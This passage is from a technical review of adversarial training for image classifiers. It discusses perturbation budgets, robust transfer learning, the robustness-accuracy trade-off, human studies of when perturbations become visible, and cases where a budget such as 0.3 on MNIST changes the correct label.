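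A weak attack matters more at a large budget because it can miss more harmful changes. The TRADES model trained at 16/255 classified 37.0% of pictures correctly under a single-step attack of that size, but only 10.1% under GAMA. For the PGD model, the figures were 46.4% and 26.7%. The larger drop for TRADES is consistent with it having trained on changes far less harmful than the worst ones. On SVHN, though, Addepalli and colleagues got better results with the KL divergence than with the usual loss, so these figures aren't a general case against using it.

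Starting from a model that is already robust to smaller changes also helps. Combining AWP with this approach, which comes from Shaeiri and colleagues, and training up to 16/255 gave 75.3% accuracy on clean pictures, 47.5% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 22.6% under GAMA at 16/255. All three are higher than with AWP training at 16/255 throughout. A poor result at a large ε may therefore be due more to how the network reached that budget than to the budget itself.

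### Budgets for models that move to a new task

Developers often train a network on ImageNet and then adapt it to a smaller dataset, which is known as transfer learning. The best training budget for the first network can depend heavily on the second dataset. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained ImageNet models at ten l2 budgets from 0 to 5. They froze each network and trained only a simple classifier on top of it for each of 12 new tasks. These are the clean accuracies for a ResNet-50 on five of them:

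| New task | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 85.4% | 91.1% | 92.9% | 94.8% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.9% | 65.6% | 74.2% | 77.1% | 79.4% | 78.2% |
| Aircraft models | 37.3% | 38.8% | 41.6% | 41.8% | 39.3% | 37.7% |
| Bird species | 48.4% | 49.2% | 47.5% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 31.0% |
| Caltech-256 (everyday objects) | 82.2% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 79.7% | 75.4% | 71.1% |

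An l2 budget of 3, spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, would change each colour value by only about 2/255.

Adversarial training raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 15 points, even though the images in the new task weren't attacked. On bird species, a budget of 3 lowered accuracy by 11 points. Salman and colleagues suggest that the best budget depends on how fine the distinctions between classes are. In their example, a single pixel determines the class, and its value is 0 for one class and δ for the other. An ordinary network can separate the two classes however small δ is, but a network that has learned to ignore changes smaller than ε can't separate them if δ is below ε.

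Resolution should matter for the same reason. A CIFAR-10 picture has to be enlarged about seven times in each direction to fit an ImageNet network, so each original pixel becomes a block of pixels and the differences between classes grow. To test this, Salman and colleagues shrank the pictures in all 12 datasets to 32×32 and enlarged them again. The best budget rose to 1 for the birds and to 3 for Caltech-256, where a budget of 3 gave 59.8% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for the ordinary network. They don't consider the result conclusive, but the test is fairly direct because the objects and labels stayed the same and only the fine detail was lost.

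If the developer retrains the whole network on the new task, the perturbation budget used in the original training matters much less. In the best configurations, the advantage of robust models on CIFAR-10 fell from 14 points to one.

These experiments measured clean accuracy. A developer who wants robustness on the new task can start from a robust ImageNet model, as *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) did. Its ImageNet model, trained to withstand changes of 5/255, correctly classified 59% of clean pictures and about 27% of pictures attacked with 20-step PGD at the same budget. Models adapted from robust networks classified clean pictures more accurately than models trained adversarially on the new task, but they were less robust.

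However, most publicly available networks were trained without adversarial examples. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) used adversarial training to fine-tune six such networks on five datasets. Even a budget of 1/255 reduced clean accuracy by as much as 14% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. At larger budgets, some networks learned almost nothing.

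The networks took longer to begin learning the new task as the budget rose. At a budget of 4/255, one network's accuracy began to climb after about 10 passes over the Caltech-256 data, about 25 over a dataset of car models and more than 30 over one of aircraft. Longer delays went with lower final accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore start with a budget of zero, let the network adapt, then raise the budget at a constant rate to its final value. Their results for Swin, an image network, show how much this schedule can matter. They tested each model with attacks at its final training budget.

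| Dataset | Final budget | Clean, fixed | Clean, rising | Robust, fixed | Robust, rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 4/255 | 80.0% | 85.4% | 57.2% | 56.4% |
| | 8/255 | 68.9% | 80.3% | 38.1% | 38.7% |
| Cars | 4/255 | 60.2% | 84.7% | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| | 8/255 | 13.2% | 78.0% | 5.6% | 23.5% |
| Aircraft | 4/255 | 7.7% | 73.8% | 4.8% | 32.0% |
| | 8/255 | 4.2% | 69.2% | 2.7% | 22.4% |
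| Dog breeds | 4/255 | 61.9% | 72.7% | 26.9% | 24.3% |
| | 8/255 | 46.1% | 60.5% | 11.1% | 8.7% |

For cars and aircraft, the rising budget turned a failed model into a usable one. For dog breeds, it raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness by two or three points, so it doesn't remove the trade-off between the two. Ngnawé and colleagues prefer to judge models by their average accuracy over all test budgets from zero to the final one, and by that measure the rising budget gave better results for dog breeds as well.

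### Whether the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable

In the worked example, the loss of accuracy comes from the data, and neither more examples nor a better network could remove it. Tsipras and colleagues contrast this with a model by Schmidt and colleagues. In that model, robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning, but a classifier with unlimited data can be both accurate and robust. According to *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026), Preetum Nakkiran has proposed that the loss occurs because the networks are too simple.

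One objection to the idea that the conflict between robustness and accuracy lies in the data is that people recognise photographs well and small changes rarely fool them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile details that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may still depend on such details and lose accuracy when they can no longer use them.

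The recent paper *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy* proves that if the network is flexible enough, the loss in geometric accuracy is at most proportional to √ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. Roughly, this limits how far the robust decision boundary can be from the ideal one. Cutting the budget to a quarter would halve the limit. This is reassuring for very small budgets, but it doesn't show how many photographs lie between the two boundaries at 8/255.

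*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies how quickly a classifier's error can fall as the number of training examples grows. It proves that, for attacks within a certain range of sizes, no method can guarantee the fastest possible improvement both on clean examples and under attack. A developer can reduce error under attack by accepting more error on clean examples, but only up to a point.

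In experiments, adversarial training can raise or lower clean accuracy depending on the amount of training data. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on a small part of a dataset, it sometimes improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, because the altered pictures worked like extra training data. As they added real examples, the benefit disappeared and then became a loss. This favours their explanation of the loss over a simple shortage of data, at least for datasets of this size. The loss can be hard to see on a very easy task. The four MNIST models in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) all scored above 99.4% on clean digits, which left almost no room for a difference.

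Larger networks lose less accuracy when the training budget rises, but they still lose some. In the experiments by Salman and colleagues, raising the ImageNet training budget from 0 to 3 lowered accuracy on Caltech-256 by 6.8 points for a ResNet-50 and by 5.3 points for a network twice as wide. Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training also did better on CIFAR-10 with each larger network. A ResNet-34 scored 84.1% on clean pictures and 53.2% under AutoAttack at 8/255, between the ResNet-18 and the WideResNet. However, Addepalli and colleagues also varied the training pictures more for the two larger networks, which probably accounts for part of the gain in clean accuracy.

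The training method matters at least as much as the training budget. With a ResNet-18 and a budget that reached 16/255, clean accuracy was 80.2% for Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training and 64.9% for plain PGD training. Most of the 16 points that PGD training lost were therefore avoidable. Some trade-off between accuracy and robustness remains, since the PGD model was more accurate under the GAMA attack at 16/255 (26.7% versus 22.7%).

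*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports still higher clean accuracy for networks trained with a budget drawn at random from a range that includes zero. Its ResNet-18 scored 92.1% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, 66.7% at 4/255 and 43.5% at 8/255. A WideResNet scored 94.2%, 69.4% and 48.3% on the same tests. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 scored 87.3% on clean pictures and 45.8% at 8/255. The attacks and training methods differ, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that much of the clean accuracy lost in 2017 didn't have to be given up for robustness at 8/255.

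## At what budget people notice the perturbation

Adversarial training works the same way whether or not people can see the perturbations. Visibility affects the choice of budget only indirectly, through the attacks a developer expects and through the labels, which remain correct as long as the perturbations are invisible.

Researchers have often guessed the limit of visibility. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) put it at about 15 out of 255 for noise spread evenly over the picture, judging only by its example pictures. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), Sen, Zhu and colleagues reviewed 32 papers, 27 of which measured attacks with norms. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, half used norms because other papers did, and the rest gave no reason.

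### What people spotted

Redgrave and Czajka surveyed 330 people online. Each participant first saw two example pairs, each with an unaltered and an altered picture. The first pair used an alteration of 8/255, and the second used 1/255 to show how hard the task could be. The participant then judged whether each of 50 bird photographs of 224×224 pixels was perturbed. The set consisted of ten photographs, each shown unaltered and altered at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

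People almost always missed the smallest changes. They spotted most of the altered pictures from 4/255 upwards and over 80% at 8/255.

Four in five of the pictures were altered, so someone who answered "perturbed" every time would have caught them all. The detection rates therefore mean little without the false-alarm rate on clean pictures, which Redgrave and Czajka plot but don't discuss. That rate was probably low, because people rarely flagged pictures altered at 1/255, which look much like clean ones. If people had only been guessing, the detection rate wouldn't have risen with the budget. But the examples had taught participants what to look for, and seeing each bird five times may also have helped them.

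In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019) studied networks that locate a person's joints in a photograph. They showed 36 people 31 pairs of pictures, with the original on the left and an altered version on the right. Participants rated each pair 1 if they saw no difference, 2 if they saw a difference that wasn't annoying, and 3 if the difference was annoying. The researchers didn't test budgets below 1/255 because a screen can't display a smaller step.

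| Budget | Average rating | Published chance of noticing | Implied share of ratings of 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.14 | 1% | 13% |
| 2/255 | 1.15 | 1% | 14% |
| 4/255 | 1.44 | 17% | 39% |
| 8/255 | 1.96 | 48% | 66% |
| 16/255 | 2.54 | 78% | 88% |
| 32/255 | 2.86 | 98% | 97% |

On average, people found the changes mild up to 8/255 and clear from 16/255. But the published chances of noticing look too low at most budgets. Shah and colleagues assumed that the ratings at each budget followed a normal distribution, and their figures match the chance of a rating above 2. However, a rating of 2 also meant that the viewer saw a difference. If only 17% of the ratings at 4/255 had been 2 or 3, the average could not have exceeded 1.35, but it was 1.44. The last column gives the share of 2s and 3s that fits both the published averages and chances.

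Every pair contained an altered picture, so the study can't show how often these viewers would have reported a difference between identical pictures. False alarms may explain most of the 13% at 1/255, especially since doubling the budget to 2/255 hardly changed the ratings.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found much lower detection rates in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. Participants labelled 50 pictures as perturbed or clean, half of them altered by the paper's own attack on vision-language models. They flagged 27.4% of the altered pictures at 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and 42% at 16/255, twice that budget. They also flagged 6.9% of the clean pictures in the 8/255 test and 2% in the 16/255 test, so lucky guesses can account for only a small part of the detection rates.

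Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, got almost the opposite result. Eight people looked at pictures one at a time, 50 from each of four attacks and 50 clean ones, and said whether each was original or modified. They called 8.5% of the clean pictures modified, compared with 43%, 81%, 81% and 88.5% for the four attacks. One of the attacks at 81% was Shaar and colleagues' own, which had a soft budget of 16/255, meaning that larger changes were penalized but still possible. The other three attacks may have had different budgets. With only eight viewers, the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap between the attack with the lowest rate and the other three is too wide for the small sample alone to explain.

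For photographs of roughly this size, a perturbation of 2/255 seems to be invisible to nearly everyone, and 4/255 is near the limit of what people can see when they look carefully. This agrees with what Schlarmann and colleagues judged by eye. At 8/255, people noticed the change more often than not in two of the three studies that tested it, so the common description of this budget as imperceptible fits less well, though it can be true of a particular attack and a casual viewer.

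### Equal budgets, unequal visibility

Zhao and colleagues also compared four attacks with a budget of 16/255. They showed each of ten people ten pictures from each attack, told them that exactly half of the 40 pictures were perturbed, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. In fact, all 40 were. People picked 84% of the pictures from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and 30% and 32% from two versions of the attack that Zhao and colleagues were studying. Since everyone had to pick half of the pictures, these percentages rank the attacks by how perturbed they looked but aren't detection rates. Because the attacks all had the same budget, it can't explain the differences between them.

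*Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal, 2021) found a similar spread. The study tested four attacks that stop face-recognition software from matching two photographs of the same person. Online workers first saw an example with a very large change, at ε = 50. Each then looked at ten faces and answered "altered", "not altered" or "can't tell". Eleven workers judged each face, and the table shows how often the majority answer was right. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

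| Attack | ε = 12 | ε = 16 | ε = 20 | Average l2 change at ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 47% | 64% | 60% | 5.4 |
| Bandits | 42% | 60% | 54% | 5.8 |
| SimBA | 56% | 55% | 59% | 4.4 |
| Square | 71% | 95% | 97% | 11.6 |

At an ε of 12, people's verdicts on NES and Bandits were no better than chance, and at 16 they were right about 60% of the time. That figure includes correct verdicts on unaltered faces, so people didn't necessarily spot 60% of the altered ones. The results are also noisy. With 100 faces per attack, luck alone can easily move a figure by five points, and the result for Square dropped to 60% at an ε of 14. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues don't state the unit of their ε, so their 12 and 16 may not correspond to 12/255 and 16/255.

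The attacks differ by much more than this noise. Square was easy to see partly because it uses its full budget on every face, while the others often use much less. But the average size of the change doesn't fully explain how visible an attack was. By a measure based on SSIM, NES at ε = 50 distorted the faces more than Square did at ε = 16 (0.062 against 0.052), yet the verdicts were right less often for NES (82%) than for Square (95%).

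ε doesn't reflect how many colour values change, where they are or what pattern they make. Sen and colleagues tested how much these things matter by letting people adjust the change themselves. Participants saw a photograph of 299×299 pixels and pressed a key to strengthen the alteration until they could just notice it. They could go back to the original at any time. Sen and colleagues slipped in four trials with an obvious jump to catch people who weren't paying attention, which left 42 of the 68 participants.

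Most of the alterations were artificial. They moved a chosen set of colour values by the same amount, making dark values lighter and light values darker. These are the median changes, out of 255, at which people noticed:

| Photograph | What changed | Noticed at |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | A patch of 8×12 pixels | 35 |
| Cat | A patch of 101×101 pixels | 12 |
| Cat | 288 red values scattered at random | 62 |
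| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 |
| Panda | A patch of 101×101 pixels | 6 |
| Panda | The whole picture | 9.5 |
| Panda | FGSM noise over the whole picture | About 4 |

A larger patch was easier to see than a smaller one, and changes around the eyes were easier to see than the same number of changes elsewhere. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that norms treat all pixels alike, even though some, such as those along edges, matter more to people. In the panda picture, changes to the whole image were harder to notice than changes to only the middle, even though they altered nearly nine times as many values. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the patch stood out against the panda's black and white fur.

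People noticed FGSM noise more easily than any other alteration in the table. It changed the same colour values as the other whole-picture alteration, but people saw it at less than half the size. This matters for adversarial training, which uses attacks of this kind. The threshold of about 4 also agrees well with the bird survey, in which people began to spot most alterations at 4/255.

No norm could account for these results. Two of the cat alterations changed the same number of values, so under any norm people should notice them at the same size, but the medians were 62 and 37. The 3-norm, which is the cube root of the sum of the cubed changes, came closest of the measures tested but left a lot of variation unexplained. SSIM and the Wasserstein distance didn't match what people noticed either.

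An attacker can hide a large change in the busy parts of a picture, where nearby pixels already differ a lot. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues, 2020) compares an ordinary multi-step attack with a version that changes only these parts. The restricted version needs more steps because it can change fewer pixels, so it alters those pixels more. The largest pixel change can therefore increase while the alteration becomes harder to see.

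Göpfert and colleagues tested this on 35 people with 80 photographs. Each photograph appeared in three pairs: the original with itself, with the ordinary attack and with the hidden attack. Participants saw each pair for five seconds and answered "identical" or "different". On average, they called pairs with the ordinary attack identical less than half the time and pairs with the hidden attack identical more than half the time. The test shows that people still called pairs with the hidden attack identical less often than pairs that really were identical, so Göpfert and colleagues go too far when they write that people didn't perceive the hidden attacks as different from the originals.

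### LPIPS and SSIM at each budget

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, calculated LPIPS and SSIM for a large set of 256×256-pixel pictures altered to fool detectors of AI-generated images. A higher LPIPS or a lower SSIM means a larger difference from the original.

| Budget | Average LPIPS | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

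Raising ε from 8/255 to 16/255 more than doubles LPIPS. The scores also vary widely between pictures at the same budget. At 8/255 their standard deviation is 0.07, almost as large as the average, so some pictures score worse at 8/255 than others do at 16/255. To make every training picture look about equally close to its original, a developer would have to set ε separately for each one.

Eddoubi and colleagues warn that neither score shows whether a person would notice the change, and they don't call even their smallest perturbations imperceptible. The average SSIM at 16/255 is lower than that of a visibly blurred image of a boat in an experiment by Wang, Bovik and colleagues, but the comparison is rough because adversarial noise doesn't look like blur.

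Goodfellow and colleagues' objection to measuring distance inside a network applies here too. Sen and colleagues compared pictures by Inception V3's internal responses. A picture of a macaw with barely noticeable PGD noise was 13.6 units from the original, while one with barely noticeable red dots was 1.8 units away. The larger distance is expected, because the PGD attack was designed to change that network's responses. LPIPS uses different layers and usually a different network, but it could overstate the visibility of adversarial noise for the same reason.

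### Why the surveys disagree

At 8/255, people spotted over 80% of the altered birds in Redgrave and Czajka's study but only 27% of the pictures in the study by Zhao and colleagues. Redgrave and Czajka first showed participants examples at two budgets, and most of the pictures that followed were altered. Participants may therefore have expected alterations and answered "perturbed" more readily when unsure. This may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because four in five of the pictures in the study by Shaar and colleagues were also altered, and viewers still accepted over 90% of the clean ones.

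In all of these studies, researchers asked participants to look for changes. Someone scrolling past a picture online would probably notice fewer than the participants did.

In the pose-estimation study, people who saw the original beside the altered picture did worse at 8/255 than those who judged the birds one at a time, even though seeing both ought to make changes easier to find. The repeated birds may have given viewers something to compare, but other differences between the studies probably mattered more. A user who comes across a doctored picture rarely has the original, so for a developer defending against that kind of attack, results from pairs are likely to put the limit of visibility too low.

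The attack itself probably explains much of the rest. Göpfert and colleagues note that visibility depends on the attacked model, the data, the method and how certain the attacker wants the model to be of the wrong answer. Most of these studies attacked ordinary networks, whereas adversarial training attacks a network that is becoming robust. Attacks on robust networks can make a picture look partly like another class, as with the frog and the deer. We can't tell from these surveys whether such changes are easier or harder to notice than the noise they used.

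Resolution is the largest gap in the evidence. The bird photographs and those of Sen and colleagues were far larger than the 32×32 pictures of CIFAR-10, for which 8/255 is the standard budget. The cat experiment suggests that people need a larger ε to notice a change that covers a smaller area, which would make 8/255 easier to miss on a thumbnail. But enlarging a thumbnail turns each altered pixel into a visible block, which could make the change easier to notice. The surveys therefore support a limit of roughly 2/255 to 4/255 for hidden changes to photographs, but they don't establish a limit for CIFAR-10.

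## At what budget the perturbation changes the correct label

Training on a visibly altered picture teaches the network a wrong answer only if people would no longer give the picture its original label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write ε* for the size of the smallest change that gives a picture a new label:

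$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\big\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta) \text{ is a label other than } y\big\}$$

Here y is the correct label of picture x, and O(x + Δ) is the label people would give the altered picture. Changes that leave nothing recognisable don't count. Each picture has its own ε*, and nobody can compute it without asking people.

### Why no single budget avoids both errors

When a picture is slightly perturbed, a classifier can err by changing its answer although the correct label is still the same, which is the familiar adversarial example. It can also err by keeping its answer when the correct label has changed, which Tramèr and colleagues call an invariance-based adversarial example. Adversarial training only works against the first error. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by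 the same five researchers, gives the extreme case of a useless classifier whose answer no attack can change because it assigns every picture the same label.

Suppose a change of 0.35 can turn a certain handwritten 3 into a 5, so its ε* is 0.35, while lightening the background of the same 3 by 0.45 leaves it easy to read. A network robust up to 0.3 may still misread the lightened 3. A network robust up to 0.4 may also misread it, and calls the 5 a 3. A network robust up to 0.45 reads the lightened 3 correctly but still calls the 5 a 3. Any budget that covers the lightened 3 also covers the 5, because the 5 is closer to the original in the l-infinity norm.

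A network trained at a small budget may happen to read the lightened 3 correctly, but robustness within that budget doesn't guarantee it. A network that is robust beyond ε* is certain to get the 5 wrong.

The problem would disappear if the distance measure always placed pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had one could compare a new picture with one example of each class and assign it the class of the nearest.

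On photographs, the l2 size of a change is a poor guide to whether the correct label changes. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an l2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm left the goldfinch looking the same. A classifier that ignores every change of this size will give the pineapple the same label as the goldfinch.

Once every colour value can move by half its range, or about 128/255, any picture can be turned into the uniform grey square that Mądry and colleagues described. Robust accuracy then can't exceed the share of the most common class, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, so a useful budget has to be smaller. For a low-contrast picture whose values span only 50 steps in each colour channel, a budget of 25/255 is enough to make it one flat colour. People will often change their answer, or give up, well before the picture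 is flat.

### Handwritten digits at 0.3 and 0.4

Tramèr and colleagues tried to change the correct labels of 100 MNIST test digits to find out how often budgets used for the dataset exceed ε*. For each digit, their program searched for a close match among training digits of other classes, including slightly rotated, shifted and resized copies. It then moved every pixel value in the test digit as far towards the match as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

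Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on the same new digit.

| Budget | Method | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

The evaluators agreed almost perfectly on the unaltered digits, so careless answers can't explain these results. The program clearly missed many possible changes at 0.4, and a more skilful editor might have raised the percentages for the handmade changes too, so all four percentages are best read as minimums.

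The standard MNIST budget of 0.3 is large enough to change the correct label of about a quarter of the digits. Most digits remain readable at that budget, but adding a faint grey stroke in the right place and partly dimming the original strokes can evidently suggest another digit.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a certified model, which has a mathematical proof that for at least 87% of the MNIST test digits, no change of up to 0.4 can stop it from giving the original label. On the program's 100 pictures at 0.4, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade pictures it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label is still right after the picture is changed.

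Ordinary training did better than adversarial training on these pictures. On the digits whose labels had changed at 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 16% for a network trained with PGD at 0.3. On those whose labels had changed at 0.3, the figures were 33% and 0%. The sets are small, and even the undefended network was wrong about half the time or more, but every robust model that Tramèr and colleagues tried did worse.

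They then trained a series of networks with PGD at budgets up to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the network agreed with people about the changed digits. The usual measure of robustness moved the other way:

| Training budget | Accuracy under PGD at 0.3 | Accuracy under PGD at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

A developer who looked only at this table would choose 0.4. The network trained at 0.2 is in some ways the worst choice, because it gained almost no robustness at 0.3 and its labels still matched people's less often than the undefended network's did.

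A network can learn to ignore changes this large and still score well on ordinary MNIST digits because the digits are centred, upright and almost entirely black and white, so the dataset contains few pictures that lie between two digits. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier that first turns pixels with values below 0.5 black and those above 0.5 white. This step makes the classifier very robust by removing most small perturbations, but it also removes a grey stroke with a value of 0.4, which any person would see. They show a 1 and a 4 that become identical after this step.

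Tramèr and colleagues show the same problem in a small mathematical example. One feature is always +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign determines the correct label. A second feature is +1 or −1, and its sign matches the label in, say, 99.5% of the dataset, but only because whoever assembled the dataset left out the unusual cases. A classifier that uses only the second feature is 99.5% accurate against attacks of size 0.99, judged by the original labels. But an attacker can reverse the sign of the first feature, and with it the correct label, by changing that feature by slightly more than 0.5, and the classifier's prediction will stay the same.

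More varied training data helps somewhat. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits before attacking them, the networks were harder to make robust at large budgets, and their labels matched people's more often. Networks trained at large budgets still matched people's labels less often than the undefended network did.

### CIFAR-10 photographs

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness. They suspected that some CIFAR-10 models had the same problem, including the one that Shaeiri and colleagues trained at 32/255.

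Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, had already tested how people label attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. They used two attacks on the robust network of Mądry and colleagues, both with a budget of 0.1 (about 25/255). After each step, one attack adjusted the picture to raise its structural similarity (SSIM) to the original, and the other adjusted it to lower the SSIM. A second study fixed the l2 distance at 6 and set the similarity at the start of the attack. Each study had 99 participants, with separate groups labelling each kind of picture.

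| Pictures | Correct, l-infinity 0.1 | Correct, l2 distance 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91% | 93% |
| Attacked, kept similar | 79% | 89% |
| Attacked, made dissimilar | 36% | 57% |

At the same budget, people's accuracy differed by 43 points depending on the kind of change. The two columns also show that a larger l2 size doesn't always mean more mistakes. Changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.1 gives an l2 size of 5.5, yet people made more mistakes in the first study than in the second, where the size was 6.

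The 36% comes from an attack meant to mislead people as well as the network, at three times the usual budget. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested an ordinary attack, which is meant to mislead only the network, at 8/255. The paper's best model classified 73.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly under AutoAttack and misclassified the other 2,629.

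Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, labelled these pictures and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, or 7.3% of the whole test set.

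In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. The perturbation changed the correct label of these pictures, which make up almost 3% of the test set. The other invalid pictures were too unclear to label reliably.

The study's best-known estimate is that people would classify only about 90% of the attacked test set correctly. The average person got roughly 1,675 of the 2,629 pictures right. Bartoldson and colleagues added the 7,371 pictures the model had classified correctly, assuming people would get all of them right too, which gives 90.46%. Their projections of how far larger models could improve level off at about the same accuracy.

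The assumption about the 7,371 pictures probably makes the estimate too high. If an attack changed what a picture showed and the model kept the original label, the picture counts as a success for both the model and people. Tramèr and colleagues found this error on MNIST.

The attack also looks more damaging than it was because the 2,629 pictures were harder than average, and the raters made mistakes even on the clean versions. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions, so their accuracy on the clean ones was somewhere between 85% and 89%. On that basis, 300 to 400 of the average person's roughly 950 mistakes would have happened without the attack, and the attack accounts for around two thirds of the gap between 90% and 100%.

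The 90% and the 727 are imprecise because there were only three raters, all from the research team. But each rater did much worse on the attacked pictures, with a drop of at least 21%, so a budget of 8/255 probably changes the label of some CIFAR-10 pictures. Leaving out the invalid pictures would raise the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, a bigger difference than many new training methods achieve.

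Contrast may help predict which pictures are at risk of a change in their correct label. Addepalli and colleagues compared attacked pictures from CIFAR-10 and SVHN at several budgets. High-contrast pictures still showed the original object at large budgets, while low-contrast ones began to show something else at smaller budgets. They judged this by eye from examples, but it agrees with the arithmetic of the flat-colour picture. Contrast also gives a developer who wants to vary the budget a signal that doesn't depend on the model.

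### Why attacks on robust networks mislead people

Attacks on ordinary networks affect people too, but only slightly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs by 32/255 to fool ten networks at once. People saw each photograph for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by patterns of noise, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. The alterations influenced their answers, although the researchers had kept them small enough that someone with unlimited time would still see the original animal.

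Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, ran an experiment with the same design and also 38 participants. Error rates were about four to nine percentage points higher with the attack than with a control, the same perturbation turned upside down, which keeps the amount of noise the same but makes the attack ineffective. In a version of the cat-or-dog test without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the attack and 8.9% with the control.

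Veerabadran and colleagues then tested budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 with no time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. In three experiments with almost 400 participants each, people chose the version that the attack had pushed towards the class they were asked about, on average about three to seven percentage points more often than chance. The preference grew with the budget. People evidently respond to something in these perturbations, even at sizes that most viewers can't see. But people can pick the more cat-like of two pictures without seeing a cat in either, so the experiments don't show that 2/255 changes any labels.

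Some researchers doubt that people and networks respond to adversarial images in similar ways. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) reports that agreement between the two was weak and varied greatly between participants and images. It fell almost to chance when the experimenters controlled for details such as the choice of images and the answer options. This is a good reason for caution about experiments that force a choice between two options, but it is less of a problem for results as large as those from robust networks.

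In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with three robust ones, adversarially trained at l2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They attacked each network using 224×224-pixel photographs from nine animal categories. People saw each attacked picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of the nine categories.

With an l2 test budget of 30, attacks on the ordinary network barely affected people's answers. Attacks on the network trained with a budget of 3 made people give a different category about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Mixing in part of a real photograph from the target category, with the same budget, had no such effect. Showing the pictures for between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference,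 so the brief viewing time doesn't explain the result.

An l2 change of 30 spread evenly over one of these photographs would move each colour value by about 20/255. That is five times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the usual budget changes the correct label. Gaziv and colleagues also tried l-infinity attacks and thought the pictures looked similarly altered, but they judged this by eye.

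Attacks produced by the network with a training budget of 3 misled people more than those from the network trained at 1. Raising the training budget to 10 slightly reduced the effect on people.

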